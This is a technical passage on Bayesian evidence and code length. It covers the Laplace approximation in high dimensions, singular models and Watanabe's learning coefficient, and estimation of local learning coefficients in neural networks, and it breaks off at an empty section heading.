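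A rough calculation shows that an average of many bad curves can have a short code length. Suppose the noisy points have variance 1. The best single distribution in the model is the flat line with variance ½, which has an expected loss of 1.07 nats per point. Suppose also that the posterior is concentrated on a noise variance of 0.1 and contains many polynomials that all pass close to the origin but spread out elsewhere with variance 1. Their average forecast has variance 0.1 at the origin and 1.1 elsewhere, which is close to the truth, and its expected loss is only 0.59 nats. A single polynomial drawn from that posterior has an expected loss of 4.77 nats, because its noise variance is small and it is far from most of the noisy points. The high-degree models therefore have high evidence because their uncertainty about the curve approximates the unequal noise, although hardly any of their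 curves are good. Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression, since the average compresses the data better than any single distribution in the model.

Their remedy is to slow learning by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. The posterior is then proportional to w(θ) p(x|θ)^η. With η = ¼, 100 observations have about as much influence as 25 would in an ordinary posterior, so the prior keeps the high-degree coefficients small for longer.

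The SafeBayesian method also uses the data to choose the learning rate η. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order, draws parameters from the posterior based on the earlier ones, and adds up the expected loss of those draws on the next observation. It then picks the η with the smallest total. The ordinary evidence would miss the problem because it scores the averaged forecast, whose loss in the rough calculation is only 0.59 nats, while the expected loss of individual draws is 4.77 nats. In the simulations, the method chose small learning rates once hypercompression began. Its predictions for the polynomial example were about as good as those of ordinary Bayesian inference on data without the points at the origin.

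## What happens when parameters are many compared with observations?

The large-sample formulas keep the number of parameters d fixed while n grows, but many models gain parameters as their data sets grow, and some have more parameters than observations. MacKay justified the Gaussian approximation to the evidence by the central limit theorem, so he expected it to be accurate only when data are plentiful. He did not say how many observations each parameter needs, but mathematicians have now largely answered that question for regular models. A separate problem is that the cost of learning may have little to do with the number of parameters, even when we know the evidence exactly.

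### How fast the number of parameters may grow

Separate coins show what to expect. Suppose we toss each of d coins n/d times, and each comes up heads exactly half the time. With a uniform prior on every bias, the evidence is a product over coins, so the errors of the Laplace approximation to the log evidence add up. For one coin tossed m times, the error is close to 0.75/m nats. With m = n/d, the total for d coins is about 0.75d²/n. *On the error in Laplace approximations of high-dimensional integrals* (2018) points out the same addition for any model that splits into d separate integrals. For 10,000 tosses in total:

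| Coins | Tosses of each | Error of Laplace approximation (nats) | Error after correcting by 0.75/m per coin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0075 | below 0.0001 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 70 | 4.6 |

In most models the parameters interact, which makes the error harder to bound. In 1995 the statisticians Zhenming Shun and Peter McCullagh conjectured that the approximation is reliable when d³ is much smaller than n. With a million observations, that means far fewer than 100 parameters. They reached this condition by counting terms, since the first correction to the evidence contains the squares of all d³ third derivatives of the log posterior. But if the third derivative stays bounded along every direction in parameter space, these derivatives cannot all be large at once, and the sum of their squares is at most of order d².

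Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, proved that under such bounds the relative error of the evidence is of order d²/n. The paper also shows that this rate is the best possible for a log density with a quartic term, and that it holds with high probability for logistic regression with random inputs. The condition is stricter when the derivatives grow with d, and moderate growth is enough to bring back d³/n.

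Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, went further by expanding the logarithm of the evidence. For the 1,000 coins, the Laplace approximation overstates the evidence by a factor of e⁷⁰. Adding a few correction terms to the evidence itself cannot fix this, but adding a single term to its logarithm removes most of the error. They prove that with L−1 such corrections to the logarithm, the remaining error in the log evidence is of order d^(L+1)/n^L. Separate coins give the same rate, because each of the d coins contributes an error of order (d/n)^L.

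| Corrections | Order of the error | Growth allowed | d at which d^(L+1)/n^L reaches 1, for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d²/n | slower than n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| 1 | d³/n² | slower than n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 2 | d⁴/n³ | slower than n^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| 3 | d⁵/n⁴ | slower than n^(4/5) | 63,000 |

The theorem uses units in which the log posterior, divided by n, has curvature one in every direction at its highest peak. Near that peak, the derivatives of order 3 to 2L+1 and the remainder of order 2L+2 must stay below a bound that does not depend on d or n. Far from the peak, the negative log posterior must grow at least logarithmically. The theorem also assumes that d is at least 2L, and the error bound gains powers of ln n when d is smaller than about ln n.

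Adding more corrections does not help once d is comparable to n. In the same units, a parameter value drawn from the posterior typically lies about √(d/n) from the peak. If d/n does not shrink as n grows, neither does this distance, and the derivatives at the peak cannot determine the integral. Katsevich and Katsevich note that models with a constant ratio of parameters to observations require entirely different techniques.

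These results support the Laplace approximation but not BIC. The Laplace error of order d²/n is small compared with (d/2) ln n whenever d/n is small, so it rarely changes the penalty much. BIC also drops terms that grow in proportion to d. For the 1,000 coins tossed ten times each, the exact penalty is 996 nats. The Laplace approximation gives 926 nats, while BIC with n = 10,000 gives 4,605.

### Error in the posterior and error in the evidence

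The Gaussian approximation is less accurate for the posterior than for the evidence. Statisticians usually measure the error in the posterior by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses with a uniform prior, this distance is about 0.007, while the relative error in the evidence is about 0.0007. For a hundred such coins, the distance is about 0.14 and the relative error is about 0.07.

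The Gaussian approximation has an error of order d/√n in the posterior and d²/n, the square of that, in the evidence. The orders differ because the largest error, which comes from the third derivative of the log posterior, raises the density on one side of the peak and lowers it by about the same amount on the other. These changes affect the probabilities of events, but they cancel in the integral that gives the evidence, leaving only smaller terms.

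In *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, Katsevich (2023) proved that the error rate d/√n cannot be improved in general, because a logistic regression with Gaussian inputs attains it. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior is therefore generally accurate only when d² is much smaller than n. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) adds a correction for the posterior's skew. Katsevich and Katsevich instead pass Gaussian draws through an explicit polynomial, which reduces the total variation error to order d^(L+1)/n^L. Choosing between models requires only the evidence, but error bars and averaged predictions depend on the posterior.

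All these conditions count every parameter, even one that the prior holds almost fixed. *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022) replaces d with an effective dimension p, similar to MacKay's γ, that can stay moderate even when the model has a huge number of parameters. If the log likelihood is concave and smooth and grows in proportion to n, the error in the posterior is of order √(p³/n). Requiring this error to be small is stricter than Katsevich's condition when p is close to d, because p is cubed, but it allows d to exceed n.

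### A model with infinitely many parameters

An example with a Gaussian posterior separates the cost of learning from any error of approximation. Suppose each observation is a noisy recording of a whole curve, made up of waves numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The amplitude of wave i is θ_i/i, where each θ_i has a standard normal prior, and each recording measures every amplitude with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior precision is then α = 1, and the data eigenvalues are s_i = n/i². MacKay's formula for the evidence is exact here, and the log-determinant part of the code length is

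½ Σ ln(1 + n/i²) = ½ ln[sinh(π√n)/(π√n)].

The sum is finite even though it runs over infinitely many parameters. When we average over the prior and the noise, the other terms in the code length add up to the code length under the true parameters, so the log-determinant is exactly the average redundancy. At n = 100 it is 13.6 nats. With only the first ten parameters it would be 9.4 nats, and with the first thousand it would still be 13.6. The formula (d/2) ln n gives 23 nats for ten parameters and 2,303 for a thousand.

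| n | Directions with s_i ≥ 1 | γ | Average redundancy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 156.6 | 153.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,570.3 | 1,566.4 |

For large n the redundancy is about (π/2)√n, so a hundredfold increase in data multiplies it by about ten. In a regular model, the same increase would add 2.3 nats per parameter. Here more data also increase the number of directions that the data determine better than the prior does, since direction i becomes one of them once n exceeds i². For most of these directions n is not far above i², so the redundancy per direction stays near 1.6 nats instead of growing like ½ ln n.

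How fast the redundancy grows depends on how quickly the prior shrinks the higher waves. If the amplitudes are θ_i/i² instead of θ_i/i, the curves are smoother and the eigenvalues are n/i⁴. The redundancy at n = 10,000 then falls from 153.9 to 18.1 nats, and it grows like n^(1/4) instead of √n. Both models have infinitely many parameters, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the difference.

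Haussler and Opper analyse a model closely related to the first, in which the unknown curve is a Brownian path, a continuous random curve with no smooth stretches. Their general method puts the average redundancy between about 3√n/8 and 3√n/4 nats when the noise has unit size. For this model, we can also compute the redundancy exactly, as ½ ln cosh √n. At n = 100 this gives 4.7 nats, while the method's bounds, without the large-sample simplification, are 3.4 and 7.2 nats.

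### Metric entropy

For larger classes of distributions, metric entropy replaces the parameter count. The metric entropy K(ε) is the logarithm of the smallest number of groups into which the class can be divided so that no two distributions in a group are more than ε apart. Haussler and Opper measure this separation by the Hellinger distance, the square root of ∫(√p − √q)². For nearby distributions, the relative entropy is about twice the square of the Hellinger distance.

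The trade-off that set the precision of a single parameter now applies to the whole class. Naming a group takes at most K(ε) nats, and coding with a distribution from that group instead of the true one adds an amount of order nε². The best ε makes the two roughly equal:

K(ε) ≈ nε².

With d ordinary parameters, K(ε) is about d ln(1/ε), because halving ε doubles the number of groups along each direction. The best ε is close to 1/√n, and the redundancy has the familiar leading term (d/2) ln n. If K(ε) grows like ε^(−a) for some positive a, the best ε is about n^(−1/(2+a)) and the redundancy is about n^(a/(2+a)). Haussler and Opper prove matching lower bounds for the worst-case redundancy, so no code can achieve a smaller exponent. Their upper bounds hold under a mild condition on the first observation, and in some cases the upper and lower bounds differ by powers of ln n.

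Smooth curves on an interval are the standard example. In *Rates of Convergence of Posterior Distributions*, Shen and Wasserman (2001) study curves whose wave coefficients satisfy Σ θ_j² j^(2p) < B, where B is fixed and p measures smoothness. The metric entropy of this class is at most of order ε^(−1/p), which gives a cost of order n^(1/(2p+1)). This is n^(1/3) for p = 1 and n^(1/5) for p = 2, or 100 and about 16 at n = 1,000,000, before constant factors. The cost of the first infinite model grows like √n because its curves have a smoothness just below ½.

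| Class of distributions | Metric entropy K(ε) | Growth of worst-case redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of N distributions | ln N for small ε | approaches ln N |
| d regular parameters | about d ln(1/ε) | (d/2) ln n |
| Curves of smoothness p | ε^(−1/p) | n^(1/(2p+1)) |
| No finite division at some ε | infinite | in proportion to n |

In the last row, the average extra code length per observation does not approach zero as observations accumulate, so the sender cannot learn every distribution in the class at a common rate.

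The added code length can also grow as a power of n with ordinary parameters. A histogram with m bins has m − 1 free probabilities, which add roughly (m/2) ln n nats. If the true density has a bounded slope, the histogram's height is off by an amount of order 1/m, which adds a further n/m² nats in order of magnitude. The best number of bins therefore grows roughly like n^(1/3), and so does the total added length, apart from powers of ln n. The half-logarithm formula remains useful for each fixed number of bins.

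Barron and colleagues mix the NML distributions of histograms with different numbers of bins, so they don't have to choose one number. They tested this on 400 points from a density with a single jump in the middle. The mixture reproduced the two levels almost exactly, while a ten-bin histogram fluctuated around them.

### Wide networks

The same reasoning applies to neural networks whose prior limits the functions they can easily express. Suppose a network has one layer of H hidden units and independent Gaussian priors on its weights. If the prior variance of each output weight is proportional to 1/H, the prior over functions approaches a fixed Gaussian process as H grows. Under a Gaussian process, the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The evidence for a given data set then approaches a limit, even as the number of weights goes to infinity. Once H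 is large, more hidden units add almost nothing to the code length, as with MacKay's closely spaced radial basis functions.

If each output weight keeps the same prior variance, doubling H doubles the prior variance of the function, and the average redundancy rises. In the first infinite model, doubling the prior variance has the same effect as doubling n. At n = 10,000, it raises the average redundancy from 154 to 219 nats. This increase of 65 nats would be the same whether the doubling added a thousand weights or a million, whereas a penalty of ½ ln n per weight would add 4,605 nats for a thousand weights.

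A general bound from Shen and Wasserman shows what replaces the weight count. Let π(t) be the prior probability of the functions whose distributions are close to the truth, meaning that both the relative entropy and the variance of the log likelihood ratio are at most t per observation. With probability at least 1 − 2/(nt), the evidence gives a code length that exceeds the true one by less than

ln(2/π(t)) + 2nt.

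This bound does not contain the number of parameters. For a regular model with d parameters, it still gives the (d/2) log n term, because π(t) shrinks like n^(−d/2) when t is a fixed multiple of 1/n. In a wide network, many settings of the weights may give functions close to the truth, and their combined prior probability can be much larger than one would expect from the number of weights.

A large network can therefore be easy to learn, but only if its prior favours functions near the truth. Shen and Wasserman found that a prior can put so little probability near the true function that the posterior converges more slowly than the best estimators, even with unlimited data. For smooth regression curves, they obtained the best rate with a prior that draws a random number of waves and then draws their coefficients. They conjecture that a similar Gaussian prior on all the waves at once gives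 slower convergence. For networks of finite width and many layers, the prior over functions is harder to describe, and the log-determinant formula is only an approximation.

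## What happens when different parameters give the same distribution?

A neural network can often compute the same function with many different sets of weights. When it can, the formulas for regular models fail, however much data there is. Such a network is a singular model, meaning that different parameters give the same distribution or that the Fisher information matrix is not invertible. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), the learning theorist Sumio Watanabe lists mixtures, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks as further examples, and observes that models with layers or hidden variables are singular in general.

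### Finite and continuous symmetries

Some symmetries have little effect on the code length. MacKay allowed for the H! equal peaks that come from renumbering the H units of a hidden layer. If each unit applies tanh, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the distribution unchanged, which multiplies the number of peaks by 2^H. When the data require every unit, the evidence therefore gives a code length ln(H!·2^H) nats shorter than the Laplace approximation for one peak. For eight units the difference is 16.1 nats. It does not depend on n, so the leading term is still (d/2) ln n.

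An unnecessary hidden unit is a more serious problem because, if its output weight is zero, its input weights can take any values, and the equivalent parameters form a continuous set. Watanabe explains in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that, in a network with one hidden layer, the determinant of the Fisher information is zero exactly when a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function.

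The model y = abx + noise shows the problem with only two parameters. Let the noise have variance 1 and let x² average 1. The slope of the log likelihood is bx(y − abx) in the direction of a and ax(y − abx) in the direction of b. The Fisher information matrix therefore has b² and a² on its diagonal and ab in the other two places, so

det I = a²b² − (ab)² = 0.

Clarke and Barron's formula for regular models contains ½ ln det I. Here det I is zero, so the formula gives a redundancy of minus infinity for every n, although redundancy is never negative. The formula fails because it replaces the likelihood with a Gaussian in a and b that is infinitely wide along the curve where ab is constant, while the prior covers only a limited stretch of that curve.

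### The prior volume near the truth

We can avoid the Gaussian by measuring how much of the prior lies close to the true distribution. Let D(θ) be the relative entropy per observation between the true distribution and the one with parameter θ. Jensen's inequality gives

redundancy ≤ −ln ∫ e^(−nD(θ)) w(θ) dθ.

Watanabe proves a lower bound of the same form, with n/2 in place of n and a constant subtracted, so the right-hand side grows at the correct rate. The factor e^(−nD(θ)) is close to one when D(θ) is far below 1/n and close to zero when D(θ) is far above it. The integral is therefore V(1/n) up to a constant factor, where V(ε) is the prior probability that D(θ) ≤ ε.

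In a regular model, the region D(θ) ≤ ε is approximately an ellipsoid with a volume proportional to ε^(d/2). For singular models the region can have a complicated shape, but a theorem from algebraic geometry still gives

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

for small ε, where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. Setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives the redundancy:

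λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term.

Watanabe proved this expansion in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* for models that contain the true distribution. The prior density must be smooth and confined to a closed, bounded set, and the log likelihood must be analytic, meaning a convergent power series in the parameters represents it near each point. Then λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number from 1 to d. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the usual leading term.

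The expected loss on the next observation is the increase in redundancy when the sample grows from n to n + 1 observations. If that loss has an expansion in n, its leading term is λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient, compared with d/(2n) for a regular model with d parameters.

### A product of two parameters

For y = abx + noise, suppose that the true slope is zero and that a and b have uniform priors from −1 to 1. Then D = a²b²/2, and the region D ≤ ε contains the points where |ab| is at most s = √(2ε). It has the shape of a cross with arms along the two axes. At a given a, b must lie within s/|a| of zero, and adding up these widths gives the prior probability

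V(ε) = s(1 + ln(1/s)) = √(2ε) [1 + ½ ln(1/(2ε))].

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table compares the two leading terms, ½ ln n − ln ln n, with the redundancy calculated from the evidence and with the leading terms for regular models.

| n | ½ ln n − ln ln n (nats) | Redundancy (nats) | One regular parameter (nats) | Two regular parameters (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
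| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

At a million observations, learning a and b adds less to the code length than the leading term for one regular parameter. Only the slope c = ab affects the distribution, so we can treat the model as having one parameter, c, whose prior follows from the priors on a and b. That prior has density ½ ln(1/|c|), which is infinite at zero, so a slope of zero is unusually easy to learn. For a true slope of 0.5, the density is only 0.35, λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and the redundancy at a million observations is 6.5 nats.

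A model with a single parameter can have a learning coefficient below 1/2. In the model y = a²x + noise with true value a = 0, the relative entropy is a⁴/2. The region D ≤ ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, and the leading term at a million observations is 3.5 nats. The Fisher information is 4a², which is zero only at a = 0. For any other true value, λ = 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter give a general bound for such flat points. If the first nonzero derivatives of D at the truth have order k, the leading term is at most (d/k) ln n. They also describe a model in which all the derivatives are zero at the truth. Its outcomes are 0 and 1, the true sequence is all zeros, and D(θ) = e^(−1/θ). With a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1, the parameters with D(θ) ≤ 1/n have prior probability 1/ln n, so the redundancy grows like ln ln n. Watanabe's expansion does not cover this model, because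 e^(−1/θ) is not analytic at zero.

### Why the learning coefficient depends on the truth

In a regular model, the leading term is the same for every true parameter. Drton and Plummer (2013) show how this changes for a mixture of two normal distributions in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. Each observation has probability α of coming from a normal distribution with mean μ₁, and otherwise comes from one with mean μ₂. Both distributions have variance 1, so the model has three parameters, α, μ₁ and μ₂.

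If the data come from two distinct components, the model behaves like a regular one and λ = 3/2. If they come from a single standard normal distribution, many parameter values produce that distribution. When both means are zero, α can take any value, and when α is 1 and μ₁ is zero, μ₂ can take any value.

We can find λ for this second case by considering parameters with both means near zero. The mean of the mixture must be within about √ε of the true mean, which contributes 1/2 to the exponent. Once the mean is correct, separating the components by δ changes the variance by α(1−α)δ², so δ may be as large as about ε^(1/4), which contributes another 1/4. The weight α is free and contributes nothing, so λ = 3/4.

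Drton and Plummer checked these values by simulation. They drew 200 data sets at each sample size from 50 to 100 in steps of ten, and used ten million draws from the prior to estimate the evidence for each. When the true distribution had two components, the redundancy rose by 1.49 nats per unit of ln n, compared with a theoretical 1.5. For standard normal data it rose by 0.81, compared with a theoretical 0.75, so most of the predicted difference between the two cases already appears at these small sample sizes.

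The learning coefficient cannot exceed d/2 if the prior density is positive at a true parameter inside the parameter space. Near that parameter, D(θ) is at most a constant times the squared distance from it. The region D(θ) ≤ ε therefore contains a ball of radius proportional to √ε, whose prior probability is of order ε^(d/2). Equivalent parameters can only increase the region's prior probability.

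In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove a lower bound on λ of half the number of directions in which the expected loss has positive curvature. The mixture with both means at zero has one such direction, so the bound is 1/2. The remaining 1/4 comes from separating the components, which raises the relative entropy more slowly than a quadratic.

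The upper bound fails for the Jeffreys prior, which has zero density wherever the determinant of the Fisher information is zero. Watanabe shows that λ is then at least d/2. For a network with one hidden layer that can represent the true function, λ is exactly d/2, with m = 1, even when some units are unnecessary. He therefore recommends a positive prior for prediction, because it makes redundant parameters easier to learn. He suggests the Jeffreys prior for identifying the true model, because it penalises redundant parameters in full.

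### Exact learning coefficients

To calculate λ in general, mathematicians change coordinates until D is a product of powers. A 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka, known as the resolution of singularities, guarantees that this is possible for analytic functions, although several overlapping coordinate systems may be necessary. Suppose that in the new coordinates D is proportional to u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂)…, and that the change of volume is proportional to |u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂)…|. Then λ is the smallest value of

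(h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

over all coordinates and all the coordinate systems. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one system that share this smallest value. For a²b² no change is needed. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, which gives 1/2 twice, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Watanabe works through a small neural network with D = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. One of the coordinate systems he uses replaces c with a variable v, where c = ab(bv − 1). Then D = a²b⁴(v² + 1), and the volume element gains a factor of |ab²|. Adding 1 to a variable's exponent in that factor and dividing by its exponent in D gives 2/2 = 1 for a and 3/4 for b. No other coordinate system gives a smaller ratio, so λ = 3/4, half the value of 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

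The table gives exact values for some other models.

| Model | True distribution | Half the number of parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two normals | One normal | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx), with noise | Zero function | 2 | 2/3 |
| Regression with a 5-by-3 matrix of rank up to 3 | Rank 1 | 12 | 11/2 |
| The same regression | Rank 3 | 12 | 15/2 |

In the regression, a product of a 5-by-3 matrix and a 3-by-3 matrix predicts five responses from three inputs. The factors have 24 entries, but the product has only 15, so even at full rank λ is 15/2 rather than 24/2. In practice, statisticians use 15 as the parameter count in BIC, which is still too high when the true rank is lower. If the true rank is 1, allowing rank 2 raises λ from 7/2 to 9/2, which adds a penalty of ln n, while BIC adds 2.5 ln n for the same change. Drton and Plummer use this difference to explain why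 BIC tends to choose too low a rank in simulations.

For larger networks there are useful bounds. Consider a network with M inputs, N outputs and K hidden units, of which only K₀ are needed to compute the true function. Watanabe proves that

λ ≤ ½ [K₀(M + N + 1) + (K − K₀) min(M + 1, N)].

With ten inputs, one output and 20 hidden units, the network has 240 parameters. If five units are enough, λ is at most 37.5, compared with 120 for a regular model with the same number of parameters. Each unnecessary unit has 12 parameters but adds at most ½ ln n to the code length.

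If no network of this size can compute the true function, using fewer units may still give a shorter code. Watanabe's bound on the excess code length is then the minimum, over the number of units used, of the total misfit plus λ ln n, where λ depends on that number. Suppose a simple approximation has λ = 5 and loses 0.001 nats more per observation than a better one with λ = 20. The simple one gives the shorter code up to about 180,000 observations. Because the evidence averages over both, a single network can change from the simple approximation to the better one as data accumulate.

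Until recently, mathematicians could calculate λ exactly only for particular families of models, such as mixtures, factor analysis and deep linear networks, and each family needed a separate argument. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ at a chosen point for any polynomial in two parameters with rational coefficients. The algorithm also applies when D is not a polynomial, if D is bounded above and below by multiples of such a polynomial near that point.

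Their method plots each term aⁱbʲ at the point (i, j) and takes the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the coordinates are suitable and the diagonal enters the region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For a²b², the diagonal enters at (2, 2), so λ = 1/2. The choice of coordinates matters for (a − b)². Its terms a², ab and b² would give λ = 1, but with a − b as a coordinate, only one square remains and λ = 1/2. The method searches for such substitutions. Earlier versions could run for ever, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a limit on the number of steps.

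They applied it to networks that use the same 2-by-2 weight matrix in every layer and square the values between layers. Two parameters determine all four entries of the matrix, and the true function is zero. For one to five layers, the values of λ at the origin are 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. At a million observations, the leading term falls from 10.4 nats with one layer to 0.3 with five. In a network with L layers, multiplying the weight matrix by t multiplies the output by t^(2^L − 1), so small weights have less effect as layers are added. An estimator based on random sampling was 10% too low for one layer and 75% too low for five. Exact values are therefore useful for checking such estimates, although the algorithm covers only two parameters.

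### Choosing a model when λ is unknown

The penalty for a singular model depends on the true distribution, which we are trying to find. Estimating the distribution first and then looking up its λ does not work. In the mixture example, the two fitted means almost always differ slightly, so we would use λ = 3/2 even when the data come from one component.

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC, can be computed without knowing λ. It raises the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1, as the SafeBayesian method does, and averages the code length −ln p(x|θ) over the resulting posterior. For any data set, one value of β makes this average exactly equal to the code length given by the evidence. Watanabe proves that this value approaches 1/ln n, and WBIC uses β = 1/ln n.

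The volume formula explains this choice of β. When β is small, noise in the data has little influence, and the weight on each parameter is roughly w(θ)e^(−nβD(θ)). Since V(ε) grows like ε^λ, the average of nβD(θ) under these weights is about λ. The average excess code length is therefore about λ/β, or λ ln n when β = 1/ln n. Comparing the averages at two values of β also gives an estimate of λ.

For regular models, WBIC and BIC agree in large samples. For singular models, WBIC can contain a random error that grows like √(ln n). If the model contains the true distribution, the error's standard deviation is below √(λ ln n/2), or 2.3 nats for λ = 3/4 and a million observations. WBIC also omits the (m − 1) ln ln n term. In a commentary on Drton and Plummer's paper, Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016) found that WBIC tends to overestimate the evidence for Gaussian mixtures, especially in small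 samples. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, traced the overestimate to a term that does not grow with n. Correcting for this term reduced the bias in experiments.

Drton and Plummer's criterion, called singular BIC or sBIC, uses known learning coefficients. If the truth lies in submodel j, the evidence for model i is approximately the maximised likelihood times (ln n)^(m_ij − 1)/n^(λ_ij). Since the true submodel is unknown, sBIC averages these approximations over the submodels, weighting each submodel by its own approximate evidence. The approximate evidences therefore depend on one another, but the resulting equations have exactly one positive solution, which we can find by starting with the smallest model.

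For one normal component against two, let A be the approximate evidence for one component. Let B and C be the approximations for two components with λ = 3/4 and λ = 3/2. The criterion takes the evidence for two components to be the positive solution z of

z² + (A − C)z − AB = 0.

With 100 observations, BIC selects two components if they improve the fit by more than 4.6 nats, while sBIC requires only 1.8. At the 1.8-nat threshold, the sBIC penalty for the mixture is 4.1 nats. If the fit improves by 10 nats, a single component becomes implausible and the sBIC penalty rises to 6.8, close to BIC's 6.9.

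Drton and Plummer prove that sBIC is consistent and differs from the log evidence by a bounded amount, under conditions that include bounded likelihood ratios between true models. Using sBIC requires no sampling, but it does require calculating or bounding the learning coefficients first. *Learning under Singularity*, a 2024 paper that proposes another criterion, notes that criteria based on the maximised likelihood are undefined when the likelihood has no maximum. WBIC applies more widely, but it requires sampling and an explicit prior. Friel and colleagues note that WBIC did worse than sBIC at choosing the rank of a regression matrix.

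### A two-part code for singular models

The volume argument gives the code length for the evidence, which averages over all parameters. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that a sender can achieve the same growth by naming one distribution and then encoding the data with it. There is a two-part code with redundancy

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term bounded in probability

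for every true distribution in the model.

The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model is within a relative entropy of a/n of one on the list, for some constant a. They give each listed distribution a name of about −ln V nats, where V is the share of the parameter space that gives distributions within a/n of it, so distributions that many parameters produce get short names. The shares overlap, but a careful choice of the list limits the effect on the code length to a constant. The sender finds the best fit to the data, names the listed distribution closest to it, and uses that distribution to encode the data.

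In the product model with a million observations and a = 1, a slope of zero takes 4.5 nats to specify, compared with 6.9 nats for a slope of 0.5. A code that gave all distinguishable slopes descriptions of equal length would lose this advantage at zero.

The spacing 1/n balances the two parts of the message, as it did for regular models. Making the spacing g times as wide shortens the name by only about λ ln g nats, but can lengthen the code for the data by an amount proportional to g.

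The theorem's main assumption is that the true distribution belongs to the model. It also requires independent observations from a finite set of outcomes, and every distribution in the model must give each outcome a probability above some fixed positive number. The parameter space must be closed and bounded, and the log likelihood must be analytic. Urdshals and colleagues say they assume finitely many outcomes only for convenience, but they call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each block of text that fills a language model's context window as one observation, which matches how some training procedures supply data. Even then, the true distribution of text may not belong to the model. Watanabe's expansion of the evidence can still hold in that case if all the best-fitting parameters give the same distribution and, near them, the variance of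 the log likelihood ratio shrinks at least as fast as its mean.

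## Can the cost of learning be measured in a large neural network?

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Researchers instead estimate the cost of learning by sampling parameters near a trained solution, testing how coarsely they can round the weights, approximating the evidence from the curvature of the loss, or adding up a network's losses on data it has not yet trained on.

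### Sampling near a trained solution

The local learning coefficient is the volume exponent λ for a small ball around one trained parameter setting θ*, instead of the whole parameter space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it from how much the loss rises when the parameters move:

λ̂ = nβ [mean of L(θ) − L(θ*)], with β = 1/ln n.

L(θ) is the loss, the average code length per observation. The mean is over parameters drawn with a density proportional to

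exp(−nβL(θ) − |θ − θ*|²/(2r²)).

This is a local version of Watanabe's WBIC. The first term in the exponent favours parameters with low loss, and the second keeps each weight within about r of its trained value. If the weights can move a long way without raising the loss much, λ̂ is small.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at θ*. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, moves the weights slightly downhill and slightly back towards θ*, and adds Gaussian noise to every weight. The researcher discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest. With small batches, a step takes about as much computation as a training step, but the estimate may be biased. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with a slower standard sampler on a network with two hidden layers of twenty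 units. Their estimates agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 observations.

### Tests on networks with known coefficients

Deep linear networks provide the main test, because Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their λ in 2024. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. It can compute only linear functions, but many different sets of matrices have the same product, so the model is singular. Lau and colleagues obtained estimates close to the formula's values for networks with up to 100 million parameters, at exact solutions and at solutions that gradient descent had found.

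Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that this formula gives the smallest λ among all the optimal parameters, so λ at a randomly chosen solution may be higher. They constructed solutions whose λ they could calculate and used them to test five samplers. Each came close to the true value at some step size, but many runs of plain SGLD diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight was accurate over a wider range.

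The errors also depended on the solution. Plain SGLD gave values that were too low at the most degenerate solutions, while the adaptive samplers gave values that were too high at more typical ones. Using the same settings for two solutions therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

No theorem yet explains why the method works as well as it does. The standard convergence proofs require a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that a linear network with N layers exceeds this limit when N is greater than one, because its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N.

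### Sensitivity to the settings

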